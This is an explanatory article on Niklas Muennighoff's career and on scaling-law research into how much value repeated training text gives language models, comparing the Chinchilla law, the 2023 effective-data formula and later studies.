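# Niklas Muennighoff on repeated training data and test-time compute

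## Who Niklas Muennighoff is, and the scaling rule his work starts from

Niklas Muennighoff is a PhD student in computer science at Stanford University who works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. He is best known for two studies. The first, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, came out in 2023, with a journal version in 2025. In it, Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2025) measured how much a language model gains from training on the same text several times, and found that up to four passes do almost as well as fresh text. The second, s1 (2025), gave a simple way to get better answers from a trained model by letting it reason for longer. Both bear on whether AI progress will slow down because developers run out of text to train on.

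The 2023 study builds on the Chinchilla law, an older formula that developers use to work out how large a model to build and how much text to train it on. The law explains why people worry about running out of training text.

### Career and main projects

Muennighoff comes from Munich and graduated top of his class at Peking University with a bachelor's degree in business administration, according to his profile at Knight-Hennessy Scholars, the Stanford scholarship programme he joined in 2025. As a student in Beijing, he built a system for reducing hate speech that came second among 3,300 teams in a Meta-sponsored competition.

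By 2022 he was working in BigScience, an open research collaboration that began with the company Hugging Face and French language researchers and grew to more than 1,200 registered participants. Its main product was BLOOM, an openly released language model covering 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. BLOOM's size is 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. In *BLOOM*, Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) list Muennighoff among the major contributors and under several working areas, including architecture, engineering and evaluation. He was also first author of the paper on BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM trained further on tasks phrased as written instructions.

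The same year, at Hugging Face, he led the creation of MTEB, a benchmark for text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. A good embedding model gives similar lists to texts with similar meanings, so a search engine can match a query to a document by comparing their numbers. Developers had mostly tested these models on one kind of task. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) tested 33 models on 58 datasets covering eight kinds of task and 112 languages, and found that no model did best on every task. One version of the model SimCSE matched the small model MiniLM-L6 at judging whether two sentences mean similar things (79.1 against 78.9), but scored only about half as well at finding relevant documents (21.8 against 42.0), so the first score was a poor guide to choosing a model for a search engine.

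MTEB is still heavily used. A community now maintains it, and *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) calls it the field's de facto reference leaderboard. *Bagging-Based Model Merging for Robust General Text Embeddings* (2026) reports results on two newer editions, a revised English version with 41 datasets and a separate version for code.

Then, in 2024, Muennighoff led 23 researchers at the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI in building OLMoE, a "mixture-of-experts" language model. Each of its layers contains 64 small sub-networks, called experts, and a learned router picks eight of them for each piece of text, so only 1.3 billion of the model's 6.9 billion parameters are active at a time. Running it takes about as much computation as running an ordinary model with one billion parameters, but about as much memory as one with seven billion. The team released the model and its training data,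 code and logs. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024) credits him with proposing and leading the project, doing the main training run and writing most of the paper.

The OLMoE team repeated some of its training text. It had about 4.06 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) and trained the model on 5.13 trillion, so the model went through all of the text once and roughly a quarter of it again. The team described this as 1.3 epochs, an epoch being one full pass through the training text, and cited the 2023 study, which had found that training for up to four epochs was nearly harmless.

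More recently, Muennighoff has worked at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists him and Alexander Rush, a co-author of the 2023 study, on the research team behind Composer 2, Cursor's coding model. The list gives no roles, so Muennighoff's share of the work is unclear. Rush writes in *A technical report on Composer 2* that the team started from an open model, Kimi K2.5, and first trained it further on a mix of text heavy in code. The team then used large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. Of the six projects Muennighoff pins to his page on GitHub, a site for sharing code, s1 has the most stars, about 6,500, compared with 2,700 for MTEB.

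According to his Knight-Hennessy Scholars profile, Muennighoff aims to help develop "artificial general intelligence that can one day help cure human diseases". Public statements by him on AI risk, alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend) or the timing of advanced AI are hard to find, and other people have drawn most of the conclusions about future progress that rest on his results.

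### Tokens, loss and compute

During its main training, a language model's only task is to assign a probability to every token that might come next, given the text so far. This is why developers count text in tokens. The model's parameters start out more or less random, and training adjusts them batch by batch to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next.

The loss measures how badly the model does at this. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a large amount of text. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.3 means that the model typically gave the right token about one chance in ten, and a loss of 2.0 means about one in seven, so a difference that looks tiny on a chart can be a useful improvement.

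Developers care about a model's loss on text outside its training set. When a model sees every training token only once, it hardly matters whether the loss is measured on training text or on other text, because each training token is new to the model when it makes its prediction. When the text repeats, the model can begin to memorise it, and its loss on the training text then makes it look better than it is. Muennighoff and colleagues therefore report loss on held-out text.

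Repeated data also requires two token counts. D is the number of tokens the model processes during training, and U is the number of unique tokens. Training for four epochs on 100 billion unique tokens gives a D of 400 billion and a U of 100 billion.

Compute, finally, is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters. The six comes from about two operations per parameter to make each prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. Compute costs money, so a developer usually starts with a budget for C and then has to decide how to split it. The same budget will pay for a large model that reads little or a small model that reads a lot.

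### The Chinchilla law

Around 2020 most developers chose large models over longer training. OpenAI's GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were trained on only one or two tokens per parameter, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). An influential 2020 analysis had encouraged this choice. It relied on the early parts of training runs, before the models had finished improving, which biased its advice towards large models with short training.

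Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, went back over the question by training more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the best split in three ways. They held the model size fixed and varied the amount of text; they held compute fixed and varied the size; and they fitted a formula for the loss to the results. The formula is what people now call the Chinchilla law:

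L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the loss that the formula predicts.
- E is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited text. Nobody can know for certain which word a writer will use next, so some error is unavoidable.
- A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size. It shrinks as N grows.
- B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from limited text, and it shrinks as D grows.

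A, B, E and the two exponents are constants estimated from the training runs. The exponents set how quickly the returns diminish. If β were one third, doubling the text would cut the last term by about a fifth, and halving it would take eight times as much text.

Because the terms are added together, a developer who keeps enlarging a model without adding text can push the second term towards zero, but the third term does not change. Beyond some point, nearly all of the remaining avoidable loss is due to the limited amount of text, and extra parameters barely help.

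The best split follows with a little calculus. With compute fixed, N times D has to equal C/6, so making the model 1% larger means giving up about 1% of the tokens. The loss is lowest where

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

which is the point where 1% more parameters and 1% more tokens would help equally. Solving for N and D, the best model size grows in proportion to C^a, with a = β/(α+β), and the best number of tokens in proportion to C^b, with b = α/(α+β). The estimates put α and β close together, so a and b are both about one half. A hundred times the compute should therefore go into a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues put the advice more simply: for every doubling of model size, double the training tokens.

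They then tested it by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters to Gopher's 280 billion and used about the same compute. *EfficientLLM* (2025) gives the token counts as 1.4 trillion for Chinchilla and roughly 300 billion for Gopher, so 6ND comes to about 6 × 10²³ operations for Chinchilla and 5 × 10²³ for Gopher. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tests. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, it averaged 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher. Because it is a quarter of the size, Chinchilla is also much cheaper to run.

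The advice to grow model size and training text together is more secure than the formula's exact constants. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which tried to replicate the work from a partial reconstruction of the original data, disputes the confidence intervals that Hoffmann and colleagues gave for their fitted constants. But two of the Hoffmann group's three methods don't depend on the formula, and they led to the same advice. Developers remember the result as a ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, which is what Chinchilla had.

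### Why the rule creates a data problem

Before Chinchilla, a developer with more money could build a bigger model and train it on much the same text. Under the new rule, the developer also has to find twice as much text each time compute quadruples.

Muennighoff and colleagues illustrate this with MT-NLG, a model of 530 billion parameters that its makers had, by the Chinchilla standard, badly undertrained. Training a model of that size properly would take 11 trillion tokens, or more than 30 terabytes of text. For comparison, the whole collection that BigScience assembled for BLOOM came to 341 billion tokens, about 3% of that. Even the OLMoE collection of 2024, some 95% of it filtered web pages, would cover only a little over a third. (Projects cut text into tokens in slightly different ways, so these comparisons are rough.)

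BigScience ran into this problem with BLOOM. It had planned to train the model on about one pass through its text, but the Chinchilla result came out during training. Le Scao and colleagues responded by training the large models on another 25 billion tokens of repeated text, which brought BLOOM to 366 billion tokens, or about two per parameter. A ratio of 20 would have required about 3.5 trillion tokens, ten times what the collection held.

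The shortage is far worse for most languages, which have several orders of magnitude less text available. Muennighoff and colleagues note that 100 million tokens is a realistic amount for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian after filtering one web collection. The Chinchilla-optimal model for that much text has around 7 million parameters, one ten-thousandth the size of Chinchilla.

Developers can also train on more than 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that this ratio gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. A developer who expects millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained on far more text than the rule recommends, because each answer then costs less to generate. OLMoE, for example, was trained on 5.13 trillion tokens, which is about 740 per parameter, or nearly 4,000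 per active parameter. Models like this need less compute than a giant such as MT-NLG would, but they need a great deal of text.

One option is to reuse the same text, but the Chinchilla law doesn't cover this case because Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it on the assumption that every token is new. The formula counts repeated tokens in D as if they were new, which can't be right indefinitely, since a model that reads one book a thousand times learns less than it would from a thousand different books. In 2023 most large language models had trained for a single epoch, and some researchers advised against reusing text at all. The main exception was Galactica, a family of models trained for 4.25 epochs, and their loss on held-out text fell throughout. But Galactica's developers had not trained a comparison model on the same amount of new text, so nobody could tell how much the repetition had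 hurt performance.

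## How much a repeated token is worth

Muennighoff and colleagues built their study around comparing repeated text with fresh text, which the Galactica work had not done. They trained more than 400 models, from 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some for as many as 1,500 epochs. In the key comparison, they fixed the model's size and the number of tokens it processed, which also fixed the compute, and changed only how many of those tokens were unique.

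### Same compute, less text

The team ran this comparison at three scales: 2.8 billion parameters with 55 billion tokens, 4.2 billion with 84 billion, and 8.7 billion with 178 billion. All three are close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20 tokens per parameter. At each scale, one model trained only on fresh text, while the others made 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 14 or 44 passes over a smaller amount of text.

The training text came from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. Each smaller dataset was a subset of the larger ones, to keep the data as similar as possible across runs, and the team reshuffled the text after every epoch. They also let runs continue after the loss began to rise, to see how bad overfitting could get. A model overfits when it learns the training text so closely that its predictions on other text get worse.

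Repeating the data a few times did very little harm. The 8.7-billion-parameter model trained on 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than the one trained on 178 billion tokens once. Scores on 19 language tasks also hardly changed. On a scale where random guessing scores zero, the 2.8-billion-parameter models averaged 20.9% with fresh text and 20.6% after four epochs, a difference no larger than the random variation between runs. The average was still 19.2% at 14 epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues saw the same pattern on OSCAR, a noisier web collection.

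The 44-epoch runs failed. Their loss fell at first but rose midway through training, and the average score of the 2.8-billion-parameter models dropped to 14.1%.

### Effective data

To predict results for other amounts of text, the team needed a version of the Chinchilla law that counts repeated tokens at a discount. They assumed that each pass through the text is worth a fixed share less than the pass before. Call that share δ. Then U unique tokens, repeated R times after the first pass, do as much good as

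D′ = U + (1−δ)U + (1−δ)²U + … + (1−δ)^R U

fresh tokens. D′ is the effective data, and R is the number of epochs minus one. The terms after the first form a geometric series, and however long it runs, its sum never exceeds U × (1−δ)/δ. Muennighoff and colleagues write R* for (1−δ)/δ. When δ is small, (1−δ)^R is close to e^(−R/R*), so the sum simplifies to

D′ = U + U·R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))

Muennighoff and his coauthors replaced D with D′ in the Chinchilla law and estimated R* from 182 of their runs. The estimate was about 15.4, which means that each pass is worth roughly 6% less than the one before.

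| Epochs | Effective data | Average value of a repeated token | Value of the last pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.97U | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 3.7U | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| 8 | 6.6U | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 10.6U | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 40 | 15.2U | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| No limit | 16.4U | 0 | 0 |

A value of 1 means that a repeated token is as good as a fresh one. With 100 billion unique tokens, four epochs would be worth about as much as 373 billion fresh tokens, and no amount of repetition could be worth more than 1.64 trillion fresh tokens.

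Muennighoff and colleagues estimate that meaningful gains end at around 16 epochs. They label repetition at 40 epochs "worthless" in the opening chart of their journal version. That slightly overstates the loss, because under their own formula the 40th pass still adds 8% of what fresh text would, though it takes as much compute as the first.

### What a small change in loss can hide

Only the last term of the Chinchilla law depends on the amount of text, and in these runs that term is a small part of the loss. A 0.5% higher loss therefore doesn't mean that a repeated token is 99.5% as good as a fresh one.

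If the three repetitions had taught the 8.7-billion-parameter model nothing beyond what it learned from the first 44 billion tokens, its loss would still have been only about 5% higher than with 178 billion fresh tokens, according to the Chinchilla law with the constants that Muennighoff and colleagues used. With the same constants, the law gives a rise of 0.5% if each repeated token is worth about three quarters of a fresh one.

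So training for four epochs can be very useful to a developer who has no more text, even though the repeated tokens are worth noticeably less than new ones. Three quarters is well below the 0.91 in the table.

### Runs where more training made things worse

In the formula, D′ can only grow as R grows, so the predicted loss can level off but never rise. But the loss did rise in the 44-epoch runs, and the formula badly underestimates their final loss. For some models trained on 100 million tokens, the loss rose at around 200 epochs and then fell again.

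Before fitting R*, Muennighoff and colleagues removed most of the runs in which overfitting made the loss rise. They expected that better settings against overfitting would make the loss level off instead, and they noted that a developer can stop training when the loss stops improving. They saw little practical use in predicting exactly how bad an overtrained model gets. They also tried a formula that lets the loss rise, fitted to 296 runs including the bad ones, but it made the returns from repetition shrink too slowly.

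This defence is reasonable if overfitting starts only after dozens of epochs, but weaker if it starts earlier, because the formula would then miss harm in the range that developers care about. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, tested this with models of up to one billion parameters and at most 16 epochs. With ordinary training settings, the effective-data formula explained 58% of the variation in loss among the runs with repeated text. A formula that counts repeated tokens as fresh but adds a penalty for each repetition explained 95%, with the same number of fitted constants for repetition. The penalty is larger for bigger models and smaller amounts of text.

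### Reading the value off measured curves

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, did this step without choosing a formula. They trained models of five sizes, from 23 million to 361 million parameters, on different amounts of fresh web text and plotted loss against tokens for each size. Then they trained the same models on repeated text and used the curves to find how much fresh text gives the same loss. If a model trained for four passes over 1 billion tokens reaches the same loss as one trained on 3.1 billion fresh tokens, the 3 billion repeated tokens were equivalent to 2.1 billion fresh ones, so each was worth 0.7 of a fresh token.

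In a second epoch, a repeated token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The value fell in later epochs, but more slowly with a larger training budget, measured as total tokens processed per parameter, including repeats. With budgets of up to 20 tokens per parameter, repeated tokens averaged half the value of fresh ones after four to five epochs. With 300 tokens per parameter, they reached that average after about ten epochs.

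Repetition was harmful in the most extreme cases. Of the 80 repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare directly with a single pass over the same text, 21 ended with a higher loss than the single pass. No effective-data formula can produce that result, because such a formula never assigns a repeated token a negative value.

Their method has its own weakness because the curves flatten. In one test, a 59-million-parameter model was trained on 25 billion tokens twice, and the second pass had an estimated value of 0.85. Changing the loss by 0.002 bits per byte of text, about the smallest difference the experiments can detect, can move that estimate as low as 0.63 or as high as 1.12. The figures for a second epoch are therefore the least certain. The half-value points are more certain because the losses differ more there.

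### Why the estimates are so far apart

In the effective-data formula with R* at 15.4, repeated tokens are worth on average half as much as new ones at about 25 epochs. Chai and Xiong put that point at four or five epochs for a similar budget.

The two studies roughly agree on the losses themselves. Chai and Xiong's results imply that four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter raise loss by around 0.01 bits per byte, or about 1%, compared with unique data. That is not far from the 0.5% that Muennighoff and colleagues measured. Most of the disagreement arises when each team converts losses into token values.

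One cause is a difference in how the harm from repetition is attributed. The full formula of Muennighoff and colleagues also discounts parameters beyond what the model's unique text can support. In the key comparison, the model stays the same size while the unique text shrinks, so the formula attributes part of the harm to excess parameters and only the rest to less valuable tokens. Chai and Xiong attribute all of it to the tokens. Doing the same with the full Muennighoff formula, at 20 tokens per parameter, lowers the half-value point from 25 epochs to about seven. It also lowers the average value after four epochs from 0.91 to about 0.7, close to the three quarters implied by the measured loss.

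The fitted R* is also unstable. Lovelace and colleagues got 7.8 on their own runs with ordinary weight decay (a setting that limits overfitting by keeping parameters small) and 14.0 with strong weight decay. When they refitted the whole formula to published runs from the 2023 study, including more of the runs with heavy repetition, they got 23.8, or 38.7 with the discount for excess parameters.

| Estimate | R* | Average value reaches one half |
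|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff and colleagues, effective data alone | 15.4 | 25 epochs |
| Muennighoff and colleagues, full formula, 20 tokens per parameter | 15.4 | about 7 epochs |
| Lovelace and colleagues, ordinary weight decay | 7.8 | 13 epochs |
| Lovelace and colleagues, strong weight decay | 14.0 | 23 epochs |
| Lovelace and colleagues, refit to the 2023 runs | 23.8 | 39 epochs |
| Chai and Xiong, measured, up to 20 tokens per parameter | – | 4–5 epochs |
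| Chai and Xiong, measured, 300 tokens per parameter | – | about 10 epochs |

Training methods probably explain some of what remains. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay and a newer optimizer, Muon. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch. In a side test, four epochs raised the loss by 0.011 bits per byte with Muon and by 0.005 with AdamW, the standard choice in 2023. The effect of model size is harder to judge. The half-value point barely changed across Chai and Xiong's five sizes, but their largest model is one twenty-fourth the size of the 8.7-billion-parameter model.

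For a model trained near the Chinchilla ratio, a half-value point between four and seven epochs seems more believable than one at 25. The advice to train for up to four epochs still holds, since it rests on measured losses. The claim that text keeps most of its value until the 16th epoch seems much less reliable.

### Training budget and model size

Few developers now stop training at 20 tokens per parameter. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (2026) collected token counts for 257 models and found a median of 210 tokens per parameter among non-mixture-of-experts models with 10 to 100 billion parameters. At that ratio, the half-value point would be nine or ten epochs if Chai and Xiong's trend holds for models that large.

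Researchers disagree about whether longer training makes repetition more worthwhile. Using models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted an effective-data formula in which R* can vary, and it matched their runs better than a fixed R* did. In their formula, R* falls as models grow and as the fresh text per parameter increases, so the four-epoch rule holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio.

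Chai and Xiong found the opposite trend for text per parameter. They argue that working backwards from a fitted formula turns tiny errors in loss into large errors in token value, and when they tried it on their own runs, the trend disappeared. But Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay, so the two sets of models may really have behaved differently. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) gives Chai and Xiong some theoretical support by proving that, for linear regression, the number of useful passes grows with the size of the dataset. But linear regression is very different from a language model, so I would treat this question as open.

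The evidence on model size is clearer. With a fixed amount of text, larger models can be trained for fewer epochs before they start to get worse. Chai and Xiong trained models of different sizes on the same 1 billion unique tokens and found that loss was lowest after about 15 epochs for a model with 127 million parameters, 8 for 252 million, 6 for 511 million, and 4 for models with 1 or 2 billion.

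When the amount of unique text grew in proportion to model size, at 2.5 tokens per parameter, the best number of epochs on web text stayed close to four at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion parameters. The important quantity seems to be the number of epochs after the first, divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. For the 8.7-billion-parameter model that trained for four epochs, this ratio is 3 divided by 5, or 0.6. For the one that trained for 44 epochs on 4 billion tokens, it is over 90.

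### Repeating only part of the text

All these results concern repeating the whole training text. Developers often repeat only a part, such as Wikipedia or books, because they consider it better than the rest, and web collections also contain accidental duplicates. Such uneven repetition can do far more harm than four passes over the whole text.

Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main setup, 90% of those tokens were unique and the other 10% were repeats of a small set of text. When that set was 0.1% of the data and appeared 100 times, a model with 800 million parameters did only about as well as one with 400 million.

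The harm peaked at middling numbers of repetitions. Repeating a large set a few times or a tiny set a huge number of times did little damage. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that a set between these extremes is small enough to memorise but large enough that doing so uses up much of the model's capacity. The model's ability to copy a passage from earlier in the text suffered most. With 3% repeated tokens, the worst case cut the model's effective size by up to 15% measured by ordinary loss, but by a factor of three on a copying test.

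Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, repeated the experiment with newer models and Chinchilla-style budgets, again with 10% repeated tokens. The worst settings raised the loss by only 1% to 4.2%. At worst, their largest model, with 344 million parameters, still did only as well as one trained without repetition on 67% of the compute. This happened when the model saw a set of about 4.5 million tokens around 155 times.

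Repeating selected text far fewer times can help. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining*, mixed ordinary web text with a limited supply of code, mathematics, Wikipedia or medical text, and repeated that supply up to seven times. For mathematics, about five passes gave the lowest loss on new mathematical text, and the best number was lower for the other subjects. Larger models did best with fewer passes when the amount of training text was fixed, as in Chai and Xiong's experiments, but with slightly more when the total training text grew in proportion to model size. Li and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the number of passes on a small model with the same number of training tokens per parameter, since a number that is safe for the small model should also be safe for a larger one.

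## How far a fixed stock of text can take training

Once a developer has used all its text, it can use extra compute to make more passes over that text or to train a larger model. For a fixed amount of compute, a larger model allows fewer passes.

### A larger model or more epochs

Stopping after one pass over the data gives up a large reduction in loss. Muennighoff and colleagues trained 93 models on the same 100 million tokens. The Chinchilla-optimal model, with about 7 million parameters and a single epoch, had a loss of 8.10. The lowest losses, down to 3.72, came with roughly 20 to 60 times as many parameters and epochs.

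To find the best split for a given budget, Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that excess parameters lose value in the same way as repeated tokens, with each further multiple of the Chinchilla-optimal size adding less than the one before. The constant that sets how quickly value falls was 5.3 for parameters and 15.4 for repeated tokens. Under this formula, a model is worth at most 6.3 times the Chinchilla-optimal size, and repeated text is worth at most 16.4 times the original text. Since parameters lose value sooner, they advised putting most of any additional compute into epochs. They estimated that the largest Galactica model, which had 120 billion parameters and trained for 4.25 epochs, should have had about 40 billion parameters and trained for almost 13 epochs.

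Muennighoff and his colleagues tested the advice with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ operations. The Chinchilla law, which counts repeated tokens as new, gives a model of 8.67 billion parameters trained for 7.1 epochs. The new formula gives 6.34 billion parameters and 9.7 epochs. The smaller model had a lower loss, 2.359 against 2.376, and did better on language tasks.

Lovelace and colleagues think the advice is wrong because of the Chinchilla constants in the 2023 formula. Muennighoff and colleagues had taken those constants from Hoffmann and colleagues' training runs instead of fitting them to their own. Both sets of runs used C4, but with different tokenization and training code. On the 29 runs from the 2023 study that lasted only one epoch, so that no data was repeated, the borrowed constants explained 71% of the variation in loss, while constants fitted to those runs explained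 99%.

Lovelace and colleagues then refitted the rest of the formula using the corrected constants. The constant for excess parameters rose from 5.3 to 3,294, which means that excess parameters are practically not discounted. Their fast loss of value in the original fit had mostly compensated for an error elsewhere in the formula. The refitted formula reverses the original advice and favors a larger model trained for fewer epochs.

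Their own formula, the one with a penalty for each repetition, leads to the same advice. Its simplest version is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1+R))^β + P × R × N/U

P is the only new constant. A larger model size N raises the penalty directly, but with compute fixed it also reduces the number of repetitions R. Because C = 6 × N × U × (1+R), R × N equals C/(6U) − N, so the penalty shrinks as the model grows.

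Lovelace and colleagues tested a version with four fitted constants by training the model that each formula picks. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ operations, the results were:

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla law | 700 million | 10 | 20.4 |
| 2023 formula | 950 million | 7 | 19.3 |
| Overfitting penalty | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.7 |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. The last two rows differ by about 0.09 in loss, five times the gap in the 2023 test. The ranking was the same at two smaller budgets.

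These experiments were small, though. The largest used less than 1/400 of the compute in the 2023 test and 1/50 of the text. The winning model had more than four parameters per unique token, whereas both models in the 2023 test had about three or four unique tokens per parameter. Lovelace and colleagues say they can't confirm their fitted exponents at the scale of leading models.

Refitting a formula doesn't change what the 2023 test measured. But the test compared only two models, and the larger one was the Chinchilla choice, so it can't rule out that an even larger model trained for fewer epochs would have beaten both. The result also fits the revised formulas fairly well. With the constants that Lovelace and colleagues fitted to the 2023 runs, the one-constant penalty formula puts the two models within 0.005 of each other, with the smaller one slightly ahead. The four-constant version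 puts the larger one ahead by even less.

With a few unique tokens per parameter, moderate changes in model size seem to make little difference. When text is much scarcer, a larger model trained for fewer epochs seems better, at least with ordinary training settings. Strong weight decay shifts the best choice part of the way back towards a smaller model and more epochs. For 500 million unique tokens and 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, the four-constant formula gave 5 billion parameters and two epochs under ordinary weight decay, and 2.5 billion parameters and four epochs under strong weight decay. The second model was clearly better, with a perplexity of 16.6 against 18.2.

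### Getting more from the same text

Muennighoff and colleagues expected that better regularization (measures against overfitting, such as weight decay) would stop excess parameters from doing harm, but they did not tune it. They did try one established method for choosing settings such as the learning rate, and it made the loss worse.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, tuned weight decay. They trained every model on the same 200 million tokens of web text and set no limit on compute. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the best number of epochs for each. With weight decay of up to 3.2, about 30 times the usual, the loss kept falling as models grew, up to the largest size they tried. The excess parameters therefore helped, which is a better result than the 2023 conjecture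 that they would do no harm.

Kim and colleagues also tested ensembles, which average the predictions of several models trained on the same text, each with a different random starting point and data order. To match their best ensemble, made of five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, the ordinary recipe would need 3.75 times as much text. They estimate that this factor would reach 5.17 with infinitely many, infinitely large models. The ordinary recipe already repeats its text, so these gains are in addition to those from repetition.

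Training the five models takes an enormous amount of compute. They have 7 billion parameters in total, while the Chinchilla-optimal model for that amount of text would have about 10 million. Running the result can take much less compute, however. Kim and colleagues trained a single 300-million-parameter model partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight models of that size, and it kept 83% of the ensemble's advantage.

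It is unclear whether the savings hold for trillions of tokens. Kim and colleagues found similar factors at up to 1.6 billion tokens, and they predict from fitted curves that the factors will persist. In a more practical test, they took an existing model with 3 billion parameters and trained it further on mathematical text. An ensemble of eight such models, trained on 4 billion tokens, averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.2% for one model trained in the standard way on the full 73 billion tokens.

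Another option is to change how the model learns from each pass. A masked diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens, using the text on both sides, instead of always predicting the next token. The hidden tokens change on every pass, so the model trains on a somewhat different task each time. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained such models on 25 to 100 million unique tokens and found that repeated text was almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 epochs. They estimated the constant for repeated tokens at about 500, compared with 15 for models that predict the next token.

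Much of the diffusion models' advantage seems to come from comparing them with ordinary models that had too little weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, reproduced the gap with 257-million-parameter models trained on 100 million tokens, where the diffusion model had a loss of 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the diffusion model's loss was 3.48 and the ordinary model's was 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so this small difference means little. Hiding random tokens during training still helped ordinary models with strong weight decay a bit. Xu and colleagues estimate that the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

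Developers can also stretch a limited supply of text by adding code. Muennighoff and colleagues trained models with 4.2 billion parameters on 84 billion tokens and replaced part of the ordinary text with Python code. Up to half of the data could be code without lowering the average score on 19 language tasks, but beyond that, scores fell quickly. Two tasks improved as soon as the team added any code, including one that requires keeping track of a changing situation.

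Adding an equal amount of code therefore doubles the text. Repeating the mixture four times gives eight times as many training tokens, which Muennighoff and colleagues expected to be as good as eight times as much unique data. That estimate is probably too high. Their measured losses imply that a repeated token is worth about three quarters of a fresh one, which would make the factor closer to 6.5. The doubling works only once, so a developer whose training text is already half code can't gain from it.

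Filtering instead reduces the stock of text. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the quarter of C4 that a model trained on Wikipedia predicted best and repeated it about twice, which improved scores on the language tasks. Removing documents with overlapping passages and repeating the rest four times did not help. Filtering was more useful on the noisier OSCAR collection, and they recommend filtering only noisy data.

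Better selection may have mattered more in practice than this suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined public training recipes and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025 and compared the resulting small models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer text collections made training 12 times as compute-efficient, while newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The collections improved through broader searches of the web as well as better extraction and filtering, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of quality. It does suggest that the amount of useful text depends on more than how many words people have written.

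Synthetic text, written by models, could also add to the supply. In one experiment, Kim and colleagues had a 300-million-parameter model generate text, then trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original 200 million tokens. The new model was better than the first, which is surprising because the first had learned everything it knew from the same original text. One theory is that the procedure works like a hidden ensemble of the two models. Mixing in the original text was crucial, since other researchers had found that models can get worse when they train on their own output.

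### When the text runs out

In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that developers would run out of high-quality English text by 2024, and Muennighoff and colleagues gave this as a reason for their study. Villalobos and colleagues later projected that developers may run out of all public text written by people by 2028, a forecast that Prabhudesai and colleagues cite. The later date doesn't simply correct the earlier one, because the two forecasts cover different stocks of text.

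A rough calculation shows how long repetition could put off the problem. Kim and colleagues cite 2024 estimates that training compute grows fourfold a year, while web text grows by only 3%. Under the Chinchilla rule, the need for text grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles every year. A developer that has just used all its text once would need twice as much after one year and four times as much after two.

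If the developer repeats the text instead, it reaches four epochs after two years. Under the 2023 formula, these are worth 3.7 times the original text, enough for 1.9 years of growth, so the developer has lost almost nothing so far. After four years it reaches 16 epochs, but these are worth only 10.6 times the original text, enough for 3.4 years. More epochs can't raise the value above 16.4 times the original text, which is enough for about four years.

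The same arithmetic gives a rough value for the other methods:

| Method | Text multiplied by | Years of growth covered |
|---|---|---|
| Four epochs, 2023 formula | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| Four epochs, repeated tokens worth three quarters | 3.25 | 1.7 |
| Unlimited epochs, 2023 formula | 16.4 | 4.0 |
| Adding an equal amount of code | 2 | 1.0 |
| Strong weight decay and an ensemble of five models | 3.75 | 1.9 |
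| The same, extrapolated to infinite compute | 5.17 | 2.4 |

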